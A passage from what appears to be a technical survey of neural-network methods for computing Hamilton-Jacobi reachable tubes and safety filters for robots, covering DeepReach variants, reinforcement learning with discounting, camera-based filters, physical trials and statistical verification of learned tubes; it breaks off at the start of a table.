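Sines also make training harder, so Wang and Wu tried mixing sine and ReLU layers in *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023). For a game with three vehicles and nine state variables, they simulated 100,000 starts with the learned strategies and counted how often the outcome contradicted the network's label. The rate was 23.5 percent with ReLU only and 19.0 percent with sines only, and adding another sine layer lowered it to 18.4 percent. One mixed network had the highest rate, 27.6 percent, but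 it labelled every start that led to a collision as unsafe, so all its errors were false alarms. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a network's errors are.

### The first tests

In Bansal and Tomlin's version of Air3D, both vehicles move at 0.75 m/s, they collide if they come within 0.25 metres of each other, and the horizon is one second. After 16 hours of training, the network's mean squared error against the exact solution was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, or a typical error of 1.4 centimetres. It misclassified 0.43 percent of the volume. A modern grid solver takes about a tenth of a second on this game, so the network has no practical advantage in three dimensions.

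Bansal and Tomlin then trained a network on the same game using six state variables instead of relative coordinates. Training took 17 hours, and the error was almost unchanged at 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. They see this as evidence that the complexity of V determines how much computation is needed. But this V is the Air3D value function in other coordinates, so the test shows that the network can handle redundant variables, not how it would handle a V that really depends on all six.

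The nine-dimensional test has two evaders and one pursuer, and a collision between any two of them counts as failure. The usual shortcut, taking the union of tubes computed for each pair, misses states in which an evader can dodge the pursuer only by hitting the other evader. After 20 hours of training, the learned tube included such states. In a simulation started from one of them, the pursuer forced the evaders to collide with each other. In another, started just outside the tube, both evaders narrowly escaped. The argument against the pairwise shortcut is sound, but two simulations can't show that the learned tube is the right size.

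The last test was a reach-avoid problem with ten state variables. One car had to pass a stranded vehicle while another approached in the opposite lane, and the two cars cooperated. Their planned paths led to a collision. With the learned controller, the oncoming car swerved toward the kerb, the other turned more tightly around the stranded vehicle, and both reached their goals. Training took 25 hours. The same network also handled a second scenario in which only the oncoming car gave way.

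Bansal and Tomlin call the curse of dimensionality a limitation of "any dynamic programming-based method" and do not claim to have overcome it in general. They suggest that the value functions of many robots may have a simpler, low-dimensional structure that a network can exploit. They also acknowledge that a network will inevitably make errors, which makes it hard to give guarantees.

### Building in the boundary condition

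The original loss only encourages the network to match g at τ = 0, and an error there spreads to every later time. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed this source of error by writing the value function as

V(τ, x) = g(x) + τ N(τ, x)

where N is the network's output. At τ = 0 the second term vanishes, so V equals g whatever the weights are. The loss then needs only the residual, and nobody has to choose λ.

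Most of their test systems have no exact solution, so they measured the recovered volume. This is the share of states that still count as safe, or as able to reach a goal, after the statistical correction that Lin and Bansal describe in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023). The correction tightens the threshold until at most about one accepted state in 10,000 is wrong. The averages over five training runs were:

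| System | State variables | DeepReach | Exact boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimless wheel, a simple model of walking | 2 | 44.1% | 51.4% |
| Vehicle among five obstacles | 5 | 41.4% | 61.1% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.4% | 33.4% |
| Three aircraft | 9 | 62.3% | 68.6% |

Without the factor τ, the formula becomes V = g + N, and this version did worse than the original DeepReach on every system except the rocket.

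For the vehicle among obstacles, a coarse grid solution was available. Before the correction, the two methods captured 95 and 92 percent of the reference volume. After it, they differed by 20 percentage points. The correction depends on the worst errors, which Singh and colleagues suspect lie in the narrow gaps between obstacles. A method can therefore agree well with a known solution overall and still make errors that matter a great deal for safety.

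### Labels from simulated trajectories

Training can settle on a wrong solution even when the network satisfies the boundary condition exactly. Feng and colleagues showed this with a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling 3 metres apart. The state is the drone's height and vertical speed, and a constant sets the strength of the thrust. DeepReach with the exact boundary condition had a mean squared error of 7.81, which is a root-mean-square error of about 2.8 metres if V is measured as a distance, and it labelled far too many states safe. Feng and colleagues also warn that the training loss can be low when the solution is badly wrong.

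To fix this, they gave the network approximate values of V at some states. They computed these labels with model predictive control, which simulates many control sequences and picks the best. From a random state, their program tries 100 random sequences and keeps the one with the largest safety margin. It then tries variations of that sequence, for ten rounds in all. The label is the smallest value of g along the best trajectory. Since a better control might exist, the label can be too low but not too high, apart from simulation errors.

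Later states on the same trajectory also receive labels, so 300 starts gave about 10,000 labels in roughly one second. Random search works poorly over long horizons, so the program searches only 0.2 seconds ahead and uses the network's value at the end of that interval. It computes new labels each time training advances another 0.2 seconds. These labels can be too high if the network's value is too high. In a final phase, training penalizes false-safe states much more heavily than other errors.

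Feng and colleagues compared training on the equation alone, on labels alone, and on both. They allowed one wrong state in 1,000 and recovered these volumes:

| System | State variables | Equation | Labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2 | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 38.2% | not tested | 97.1% |

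For the drone, the true safe set fills 26.2 percent of the space, so the combined method recovered nearly all of it, with a mean squared error of 0.009. Training on ten million labels without the equation gave an error of 0.41 and a noisy value function with no certifiable safe set. The labels guide training toward the right solution, and the equation constrains the values at states between the labeled ones.

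The 40-dimensional result is less impressive than it sounds. One variable, the publisher, influences 39 others that don't influence each other, so the problem splits into two-dimensional pieces. Because of this split, Feng and colleagues also know the true tube. The last row gives the share of it that each method recovered.

### Labels for a game with an opponent

Feng and colleagues did not include disturbances. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) extends the labels to two players. Searching for the best control and the worst disturbance together is difficult, so the method runs two separate searches. The first looks for the best control against a disturbance that follows the strategy implied by the network's current gradient. The second looks for the worst disturbance against a control that follows the strategy implied by the same gradient. The network trains on both sets of labels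 and on the residual.

If both searches were perfect, the first label would be at least the true value, because an imperfect disturbance is easier to escape, and the second would be at most the true value, because an imperfect control is easier to defeat. But the searches try only 100 sequences per round, so either label can be too high or too low. Givens and colleagues also note that MADR still penalizes positive and negative residuals equally.

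Teoh and colleagues compared MADR and plain DeepReach with a reference solution in a six-dimensional pursuit game lasting three seconds. The true tube fills 7.51 percent of the region they examined. MADR's tube filled 7.82 percent and DeepReach's filled 4.60 percent, so DeepReach missed at least 39 percent of the true tube. DeepReach still had an overlap score of 0.969 out of 1, evidently because the score measures overlap between the safe sets, which are much larger than the tubes.

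Another test used 100 simulated starts that were safe but close to the edge of the safe set, against a pursuer using the reference solution. The pursuer caught the MADR evader in 17 percent of the runs and the DeepReach evader in 71 percent. It also caught an evader using the reference solution in 10 percent, though that evader should escape from any safe start, so numerical errors affect all these figures.

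The largest comparison that included wind used a 13-dimensional quadrotor that had to avoid a pillar. MADR kept the quadrotor safe in 98.9 percent of 100,000 simulated flights, compared with 86.6 percent for ISAACS, a method that trains two opposing controllers by trial and error. This system has no exact solution. Teoh and colleagues leave error bounds and formal guarantees to future work.

### Choosing where to train

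Training on random states is inefficient because many of them lie far from the tube's edge. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* found that sampling more often where the residual is large gave worse results than uniform sampling on the seven-dimensional racing car. Its own method, Steer2Reach, trains on states from simulated trajectories in which both players follow the network's current strategies, with some random noise added. It needs no labels and no schedule that moves outward from τ = 0.

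Where the true values were available, Steer2Reach was more accurate than the method of Feng and colleagues. Its relative error was 0.05 versus 0.10 for the drone, 0.027 versus 0.036 for the three-dimensional pursuit game, and 0.10 versus 0.57 for the 40-dimensional system. It did much worse on the racing car, where the overlap between the states it labelled safe and those from which its controller stayed on the track was 0.74, compared with 0.96 for the method with labels. The car's equations contain terms that divide by the speed and its square, so small errors in the simulation grow and the training states end up in the wrong places.

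Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) focus on the tube's boundary in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*. They look for trajectories that touch the edge of the road without crossing it, which means the car must be moving parallel to the edge at the moment of contact. From there they trace the car's optimal path backward in time, using the optimality conditions from Pontryagin's principle. Merz also started from grazing moments, but Dallas, Lew and colleagues use the paths only to supply training states.

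Dallas and colleagues tested this on an eight-variable model of a car driving close to the limits of its tyres. With a small network and a short training run, the failure rate fell from 66 percent with uniform sampling near the edge to 30 percent. With a larger network it fell only from 50 to 45 percent, and longer training narrowed the gap further. The method therefore seems to save training time more than it improves the final result. They measured accuracy by comparing the tubes with one from a larger DeepReach network trained for longer, so any error common to all the networks would go unnoticed.

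### A convergence theorem without an error bound

In *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hofgard (2024) proved that if the loss shrinks to zero over a sequence of networks, their values converge uniformly to V, meaning that the largest error over any bounded region also shrinks to zero. The proof treats each network as the exact solution of a slightly altered equation. As the alteration vanishes, comparing subsolutions with supersolutions shows that V is the only possible limit. Hofgard also proved that networks with arbitrarily small loss exist, although training may not find them.

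The theorem guarantees any desired accuracy once the loss is small enough, but it gives no bound on the error at a particular nonzero loss. Hofgard leaves the rate of convergence to future work. The theorem also defines the loss as the largest residual over all states, while DeepReach reduces the average over randomly sampled states.

The theorem also requires V to have a gradient everywhere, and that gradient must not change too abruptly. As stated, the theorem does not cover Air3D, the field's standard test, because the failure function there is a distance minus a constant, which already has a kink where the distance is zero. Hofgard nevertheless considers the requirement unproblematic for Air3D.

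A network can have zero loss and still be wrong if its solution has kinks. With the exact boundary condition, a network that always outputs N = −1 reproduces the false solution |x| − τ − 1 from the earlier one-dimensional example, and its residual is zero at practically every randomly sampled state. If g is |x| + 1 instead, failure is impossible, but the same network gives a tube of |x| ≤ 2 after three seconds.

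Training on the largest residual can still help. Hofgard found that a trained Air3D network was least accurate for vehicles facing each other. Another 1,000 rounds of training on the largest sampled residual took about five minutes, compared with about 16 hours for the original run, and visibly improved the tube in those configurations.

### From three dimensions to thirteen

Agreement with a known solution in three dimensions shows that the program contains the right equation and that training can find the right solution, including its kinks. Such a test can also expose a bad method with little computation, as the two-dimensional drone did. But agreement doesn't show that the method will work on another problem, even one with the same number of variables. Plain DeepReach was accurate in Bansal and Tomlin's six-dimensional game over one second, but missed much of the tube in Teoh and colleagues'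 six-dimensional game over three seconds. The second network had also trained for only 1.5 hours, on a faster processor, compared with 17 hours for the first.

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. In tests by Feng and colleagues, plain DeepReach recovered nothing for the drone with two variables or the car with seven, but 71 percent for the quadrotor with 13. One therefore can't extrapolate from success in three and six dimensions to 13.

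The high-dimensional problems with known answers are unusually easy. Their answers are known because the problems reduce to smaller ones, as with two vehicles in relative coordinates or a system that splits into pairs of variables. A quadrotor that tilts, spins and drifts has no such reduction in these tests, so there is no comparable known answer to check the network's result against.

Training states also become sparser as the dimension grows. A run of 100,000 steps with 65,000 random states per step uses 6.5 billion states. That is equivalent to a grid with almost 1,900 points per axis in three dimensions, but fewer than six per axis in 13. The network has to interpolate between these states, and a test in three dimensions shows little about how well it does so.

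Simulations of the 13-dimensional system itself are better evidence, especially when there is no disturbance. For the quadrotor of Feng and colleagues, the failure set fills 3.09 percent of the space, so at most 96.91 percent can be safe, and the method recovered 93.69 percent. If the statistical correction holds, the safe states that the method rejected make up at most about 3.3 percent of the space.

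## Neural networks trained on simulated trajectories, and tests on robots

Training on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation requires a formula for the Hamiltonian and a network with accurate slopes. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, needs only a simulator that returns the next state for each choice of inputs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, but safety depends on the smallest value of g along a path. Engineers can subtract a penalty for collisions from the sum, but the result depends on the size of the penalty. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) compared the two objectives on a course with two thin obstacles. Policies trained on summed costs failed to steer around the obstacles when they started in the region the obstacles blocked. A policy trained on the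 smallest margin gave the right outcome almost everywhere.

### A safety update that converges

Let x′ be the state one time step after x under the control u. With no disturbance and no time limit, the value function satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(x′) }

A learning algorithm would start from a guess for V, compute the right-hand side, and use the result as its next guess. This can get stuck at a wrong answer, because any constant that never exceeds g also satisfies this equation, as it did the differential one. For example, if g is never below −3, the update leaves the guesses V = −5 and V = −6 unchanged, so they stay 1 apart. The update is therefore not a contraction, an operation that shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor. A grid solver avoids the problem by starting from g, but a network starts with arbitrary values.

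Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, obtained a contraction by discounting the future. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) brought this idea to reinforcement learning in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, with the update

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(x′) }

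The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, acts like the probability that the run continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ, the run ends now and only the current margin g(x) counts.

This update is a contraction. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most 1 at every state, their best next values also differ by at most 1, because the best control under one guess scores at most 1 less under the other. Taking the minimum with g can't widen the gap, multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γ, and adding (1 − γ) g(x) to both leaves it unchanged. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting guess.

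A network Q(x, u) estimates the value of applying u now and the best controls afterward. For each simulated step, the algorithm computes the right-hand side of the update from g(x) and the network's estimate at x′, then moves Q(x, u) slightly toward the result. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues checked their results against analytic and numerical solutions, and learned policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. The convergence proof covers a table with a separate entry for each pair of state and control, but not a neural network.

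### What discounting does to the tube

The discounted solution is never below the true value V. If we put V into the right-hand side, we get (1 − γ) g + γV, which is at least V because g is at least V. Further updates can't bring it below V. Every state with a discounted value of zero or less is therefore in the true tube, but some unsafe states may have positive discounted values.

The braking car shows how large the gap can be. At 10 m/s and 8 metres from the wall, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², its true value is −2. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the discounted value is a weighted average of the car's distances to the wall as it brakes, and the early, larger distances get the most weight:

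| γ | Value at 8 metres | Edge of the tube at 10 m/s | Error that may remain after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.2 metres | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | −1.3 | 9.3 metres | 37% |
| 0.999 | −1.9 | 9.9 metres | 90% |
| No discounting | −2 | 10 metres | 100% |

At γ = 0.9, the car counts as safe although it can't stop in time. A larger γ gives a more accurate tube but slows convergence. The effect also depends on the time step, since γ = 0.99 with steps of 0.01 seconds discounts the future about as strongly as γ = 0.9 does in this example.

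The usual compromise is to raise γ toward 1 during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, instead take the worst margin over a random number of simulated steps and only sometimes include the network's own estimate at the end. One parameter controls the length of the lookahead, and another keeps the update a contraction. They used the method to predict falls and collisions of a humanoid robot under a fixed walking policy, so their value function describes the tube for that policy rather than the tube under optimal control.

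Another option is to shrink future margins by a factor γ per step, which gives V(x) = min{ g(x), γ max over u of V(x′) }. This update is also a contraction, and it keeps negative margins negative. For the car at γ = 0.9, V is about −0.3, which has the right sign. But without a time limit, the value of every safe state falls to exactly zero, so V no longer measures the remaining margin.

### Discounting in reach-avoid problems

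When the control must reach a target without failing on the way, discounting errs in the other direction. Let r again be positive exactly in the target. In the sign convention used here, the update by Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues is

V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ g(x), r(x) } + γ min{ g(x), max{ r(x), max over u of V(x′) } }

Ending a run early can miss a later failure in an avoidance problem, but in a reach-avoid problem it can only miss a later success. The discounted reach-avoid set provably lies inside the true set for every discount factor γ below 1 and, under mild conditions, grows to the true set as γ approaches 1.

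This guarantee applies to the exact solution of the update, and the trained networks violated it. A false success is a starting state from which the network predicted success but its own policy failed. The false-success rates were 6.6 and 7.9 percent for two versions of a three-dimensional car model, and 20 percent for a six-dimensional lunar lander. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the learned policy from the current state before relying on it, so that the network supplies the manoeuvre and the simulation determines whether it is safe. If the simulator is accurate and there is no opponent, this check removes false successes entirely.

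### Training against a learned adversary

With a disturbance, the best next value becomes the maximum over u of the minimum over d of V(x′). Trying every combination of inputs is feasible if the control and the disturbance each have only a few possible values, but not if they are continuous. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains three networks together: a critic that estimates the value, a policy for the control and a policy for the disturbance. The critic learns from simulations in which the two policies act against each other. The control policy is then updated to raise the critic's estimate, and the disturbance policy to lower it.

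A controller can learn to beat one opponent but remain weak against others. ISAACS therefore keeps a leaderboard of past opponents and updates the disturbance and the critic more often than the controller, as *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) explains. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related training method converges locally to an equilibrium, but this doesn't rule out a more dangerous disturbance strategy elsewhere.

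If the learned disturbance is too weak, the value is too high and the tube leaves out unsafe states. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues measured this kind of error in 2021, in a game where an attacking car tries to reach a target before a defending car catches it. They took starting states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender, and replaced the defender with an exhaustive search over 59,049 sequences of turns. For 33 percent of these states, the search found a way to stop the attacker. Sometimes it did so by blocking the way to the target, where the learned defender had chased the attacker.

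### The gradient-free method of 2026

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, combine simulated steps with the backward order of a grid calculation. Let Vₖ be the value with k steps left. Then

V₀(x) = g(x), and Vₖ(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of Vₖ₋₁(x′) }

Since the recursion starts from g and has a fixed number of steps, it needs no discounting. The method divides the horizon into windows, gives each window its own networks, and trains the window nearest the end first. Within a window, training works as follows:

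1. At a sampled state, simulate one step with one control component at its upper limit and one step with it at its lower limit, holding the other components fixed.
2. Compare the network's values at the two resulting states, and choose the limit with the higher value. For a disturbance component, choose the lower value.
3. Train the policy networks to imitate these choices.
4. Train the value network on single steps with the chosen inputs and on longer rollouts with the learned policies.
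5. Correct the value network against rollouts to the end of the window, with extra weight on false-safe states, then freeze it and move on to the next window.

The comparison in the second step replaces the gradient. The sign of the difference gives the direction in which to push each input, and the comparison needs only eight network evaluations for a quadrotor with four controls. Training the policies on labelled examples avoids the instability that arises when two policies and a critic all change in response to one another.

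Feng, Sahin and colleagues compared this with the 2025 method that trains on the equation and on labels from simulated control sequences. They also tested two reinforcement learning methods, the reach-avoid method of Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues on the narrow passage and ISAACS on the other systems:

| System | State variables | Measure | Gradient-free | Equation and labels | Reinforcement learning |
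|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars in a narrow passage | 10 | Successful runs | 99.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Quadrotor at a gate | 13 | Successful runs | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | Mean squared error | 0.006 | 0.007 | 1.7 |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 80 | Mean squared error | 0.023 | 0.026 | 5.9 |

In the narrow passage, two oncoming cars have eight seconds to get past a stranded vehicle and reach their goals, so one of them must give way early. The new method failed in 286 of 100,000 runs from ordinary traffic positions. This success depended on dividing the horizon into windows, because a single network for the whole horizon succeeded in only 9.3 percent of runs.

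The quadrotor's 4.8 percent is harder to judge because nobody knows how many of the random starts could be saved. Most cannot, since gravity soon pushes the vertical speed past its limit. Two planners that search for controls during the flight achieved 0.3 and 2.1 percent, so the learned policy is at least better than those. The 80-dimensional result shows that the method can handle many inputs, but this system again splits into two-dimensional pieces, and it has no disturbance.

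Two further tests included an opponent. In one, a four-dimensional game between a robot and a person, 206 of 20,000 rollouts contradicted a "safe" label from the new method, compared with 1,569 for the grid solver OptimizedDP, whose solution had visible numerical errors. These rollouts test whether a value function is consistent with its own policies. A weak learned adversary would also produce few contradictions, so the lower count doesn't prove that the network's tube is more accurate.

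Playing one method's policies against another's is more informative. In a ten-dimensional game, two learned pursuers faced an evader that planned by random search and caught it in 88 percent of runs. Pursuers that also planned by random search caught it in 36 percent. The learned evader escaped the random-search pursuers in all 50 runs.

The method chooses only extreme inputs, which is optimal in continuous time for systems whose velocity depends linearly on the inputs. When a robot holds each input for a whole time step, a milder input may be better. On a narrow ridge, for example, steering fully left or right could send the robot over the edge, while driving straight would be safe. Without a disturbance, allowing only extreme inputs can only make the exact solution more cautious.

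### Compared with training on the equation

A kink in g or V causes less trouble for a method that learns from simulated steps, because the method never uses the slope there. Feng, Sahin and colleagues could use ordinary ReLU networks, while the sine network in the 2025 method produced ripples around the gate. The simulator can also be a black box, which is useful when the problem involves contact between objects or camera images.

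Training on the equation has an advantage when there is an opponent, because the Hamiltonian usually has a formula for the worst disturbance, whereas adversarial reinforcement learning has to find it through training. The formula uses the network's slopes, so the disturbance is as accurate as they are. DeepReach also samples states from the whole space, while a method that learns along its own trajectories may rarely visit some regions. In the attack-defence game, an unusual turn by the defender led to an unfamiliar combination of positions where the network's values were inaccurate. The gradient-free method also samples the whole space, and Feng, Sahin and colleagues expect this sampling to scale poorly to tasks with many contacts.

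### Tubes computed from camera images

For some failures, even writing down the state is impractical. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end will spill them, but nobody has a usable list of variables for the bag and its contents. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the physical state with a latent state z, a list of numbers that a network computes from camera images and the robot's own sensors. A world model, trained on recorded robot motions, predicts how z changes with each action. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed supplies g(z). The discounted update uses the world model's predictions, so the robot can learn the value function without causing more spills.

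The first test used a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, where a grid solution was available. The filter received images and the car's heading but not its position. It wrongly labelled 0.3 percent of states safe and 2.1 percent unsafe, while a network trained on the true state wrongly labelled 1.1 percent safe and 0.8 percent unsafe. From 250 starts that the grid solution classed as safe, the image-based policy avoided the obstacle in 240 and the state-based policy in 246. Working from images therefore reduced performance only slightly, at least in a simple scene that the training data covered well.

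Gaps in the training data can make the learned tube too large or too small. When the recorded motions contained no right turns, the filter was too cautious and labelled states unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a filter can also miss failures, because a world model can predict unrealistic futures in unfamiliar situations. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* addresses this with an adversary that alters the model's predictions within limits estimated from data.

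In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 percent of 50 runs, and the arm completed the task in every run that didn't fail. An alternative filter based on the estimated probability of failure reduced failures to 22 percent, but left the task unfinished in 70 percent of runs.

### Trials on physical robots

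Nakamura and colleagues then tried the filter on a real Franka arm with an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recorded motions, of which 1,000 were random and 150 ended in a spill. One controller had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the bag by the closed end. The filter reduced its number of runs with a spill by 63.6 percent, which fits a drop from 11 of 15 runs to 4. Without the filter, this controller often emptied about 85 percent of the bag, while all but one of the spills with the filter were below 5 percent. A second, carefully trained controller hardly spilled anything with or without the filter.

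Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, tested a wheeled robot that moves at constant speed among randomly placed obstacles. Their network learned from grid solutions, not by reinforcement learning, and it adapts the value function to the latest map of the robot's surroundings. It predicts g − V and can't output a negative number, so it never labels a state safe if the map shows an obstacle there. In the trials the value sometimes dipped slightly below zero, but a small buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions.

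Feng, Sahin and colleagues tested their filter on a small radio-controlled car. The network received a 128 × 128 overhead image of the track, along with the car's speed and other measurements. In simulation, the unfiltered controller crashed in about half of its runs, while the filtered controller did not crash in any of its 50 runs. The real car drove at up to 1.5 m/s on a track the network had not seen in training. External cameras tracked its position, and a laptop did the calculations.

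| Machine | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with an open bag, poorly trained controller | About 11 of 15 runs failed | About 4 of 15 runs failed |
| Wheeled robot among obstacles | 8 of 10 runs failed | 0 of 10 runs failed |
| Radio-controlled car | 3 collisions in the first lap | No collisions in 10 laps |

Even such small trials can show that a filter helps. If the wheeled robot's filter had made no difference, all eight failures would have occurred in the unfiltered runs only about once in 2,800 times. For the arm, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the filter's favour about once in 75 times. The filter's advantage over the best competing planner for the wheeled robot is much less certain, because that planner failed in only 3 of 10 runs and chance would produce that gap about once in ten times.

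The trials are much weaker evidence of how often a filtered robot will fail. Ten runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. Thirty such runs lower the limit to about 10 percent, and lowering it below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs. These figures assume that the runs are independent and take place under the conditions in which the robot will later work, but ten laps of one track are closer to a single situation repeated ten times.

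Like the recorded air traffic, these trials can't show that the edge of the tube is in the right place, because no one searched for the worst disturbance. A filter that intervenes much too early would also prevent collisions, although the car's average speed of 1.07 m/s suggests its filter was not extremely conservative.

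## Statistical tests of a learned tube: scenario optimization and conformal prediction

Running thousands of trials is impractical on most physical machines but easy in a simulator. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) used simulated trials to correct learned tubes after training.

A rollout under the learned control can check whether a state with a positive learned value is safe. If there is no disturbance, a successful rollout shows that the state is safe. The test counts every state that fails as unsafe, even though a better control might have saved it. Apart from simulation errors, the only mistake it can make about a sampled state is to count a safe one as unsafe.

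The correction changes the level that separates safe from unsafe, which is normally zero:

1. Draw N random states and simulate each one under the learned control for the whole horizon.
2. Find the highest learned value among the states that led to failure. Make this the new level, so that only states above it count as safe.
3. Draw N fresh states from above the new level and repeat, until a round produces no failures.

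If the worst failing state has a learned value of 0.2 metres, every state with a value of 0.2 or less now counts as unsafe. The level can also be below zero, because the first round includes states that the network labels unsafe. Fresh states are essential because the level was chosen to exclude all the old failures. Lin and Bansal found that three or four rounds were usually enough.

### How many simulations a guarantee needs

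Suppose that a share ε of the states above the level lead to failure. A random state then passes with probability 1 − ε, and all N states pass with probability (1 − ε)^N. To keep the chance of such a lucky round at or below β, we need

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, or N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 13.8155 / 0.0010005, so N must be at least 13,809. If that many rollouts all avoid failure, we can be 99.9999 percent confident that at most one in a thousand states above the level is unsafe. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the calculation, so the test needs no more samples in 13 dimensions than in three.

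ε is the share of states that may be unsafe even when the bound holds, and β is the chance that the sample was so unrepresentative that the bound is false. Reducing β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁶ raises N only to 36,823, while reducing ε tenfold takes ten times as many simulations. Lin and Bansal used a looser formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), which gives 75,683 for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. Each round is another chance to pass by luck, so four rounds can raise the total risk to 4β, which makes no practical difference when β is this small.

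The same reasoning works when k of the N rollouts fail. If the true share is ε, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the condition becomes

sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. Statisticians use this sum for exact confidence limits on any proportion. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, it gives:

| Failures k | Simulations needed | Observed failure rate |
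|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,809 | 0% |
| 1 | 16,681 | 0.006% |
| 10 | about 34,400 | 0.029% |
| 100 | about 156,100 | 0.064% |

With more simulations, the observed failure rate can come closer to the permitted 0.1 percent.

### Two theories with the same bound

Lin and Bansal reached this bound in two ways in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. Both methods start by giving each state a danger score, the negative of the smallest value of g along its rollout. A score of zero or more means failure.

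Scenario optimization handles problems with infinitely many constraints by enforcing only a random sample of them. Here the problem is to find the smallest number that no state's score exceeds, and each sampled state contributes one constraint. Discarding the k constraints from failed rollouts leaves a solution below zero. The theory then bounds the share of all states whose score exceeds that solution, and this share includes every failure. Because the problem has only one unknown, the bound is the binomial sum.

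Conformal prediction ranks the scores instead. If a new state comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. With k failures, the new state is therefore safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1). This probability is an average over all possible samples. For a single sample, the safe share follows a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1, whose tail is again the binomial sum.

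Lin and Bansal also proved that split conformal prediction, which keeps the test samples separate from the training data, always reduces to a scenario problem with discarded constraints. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, still described the connection between the two theories as not clearly established, and derived known guarantees of each from the other. A follow-up with almost the same title, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), interprets discarded constraints as exceptions that the guarantee permits, and calls this contribution mainly interpretive. For a learned tube, both theories give the same guarantee.

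### What the correction removed

In 2022, Lin and Bansal tested networks trained with DeepReach on four problems without disturbance, using 75,683 simulations per round. In the simplest problem, a car with three state variables had to avoid a round obstacle. The test gave a level of −0.0016, and the size of the safe set did not change. When the same kind of car had to reach a target, the correction removed 10 percent of the set. For three cars avoiding one another, with nine state variables in total, it removed 26 percent. The fourth problem was landing a rocket, with six state variables.

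They then simulated another million states from three of the corrected sets. The failure rates were 32 per million for the car avoiding an obstacle, 5 per million for the three cars, and 5 per million for the rocket, all far below the permitted 1,000.

Lin and Bansal take the large cut in nine dimensions as a sign that the learned value is less accurate there. That is plausible, but a few bad states can also cause a large cut, because the level depends on the single worst failure found. They showed this with a car network deliberately trained for 8,000 steps instead of 100,000. The level rose to 0.37 metres, more than the obstacle's radius, and removed states at every heading, although the errors were concentrated near one heading.

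To limit this loss, they trained a second small network to predict how dangerous each state was, sorted the states into ten groups by its predictions, and corrected each group separately. The recovered safe set was 35 percent larger. The second network doesn't have to be accurate, because each group has to pass its own test.

### Accepting some failures

The 2022 method continues until it finds no failures, so extra simulations tend to uncover more bad states and shrink the set. The 2023 method can stop at any level, count the failures above it, and calculate the corresponding ε, the permitted share of unsafe states. For the three cars, this increased the set from 56 to 81 percent of the state space, while ε rose from 0.001 to 0.026 percent.

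In one of their examples, 731 of 3,684,118 rollouts failed, a rate of 0.0198 percent. With this many samples, demanding more confidence raises the upper limit only slightly, from 0.021 percent at 90 percent confidence to a little under 0.027 percent at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

Lin and Bansal also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes. They gave overestimates of safety a thousand times the weight of underestimates, because an overestimate can force the level up. With ε = 0.0001, the certified sets were:

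| Problem | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
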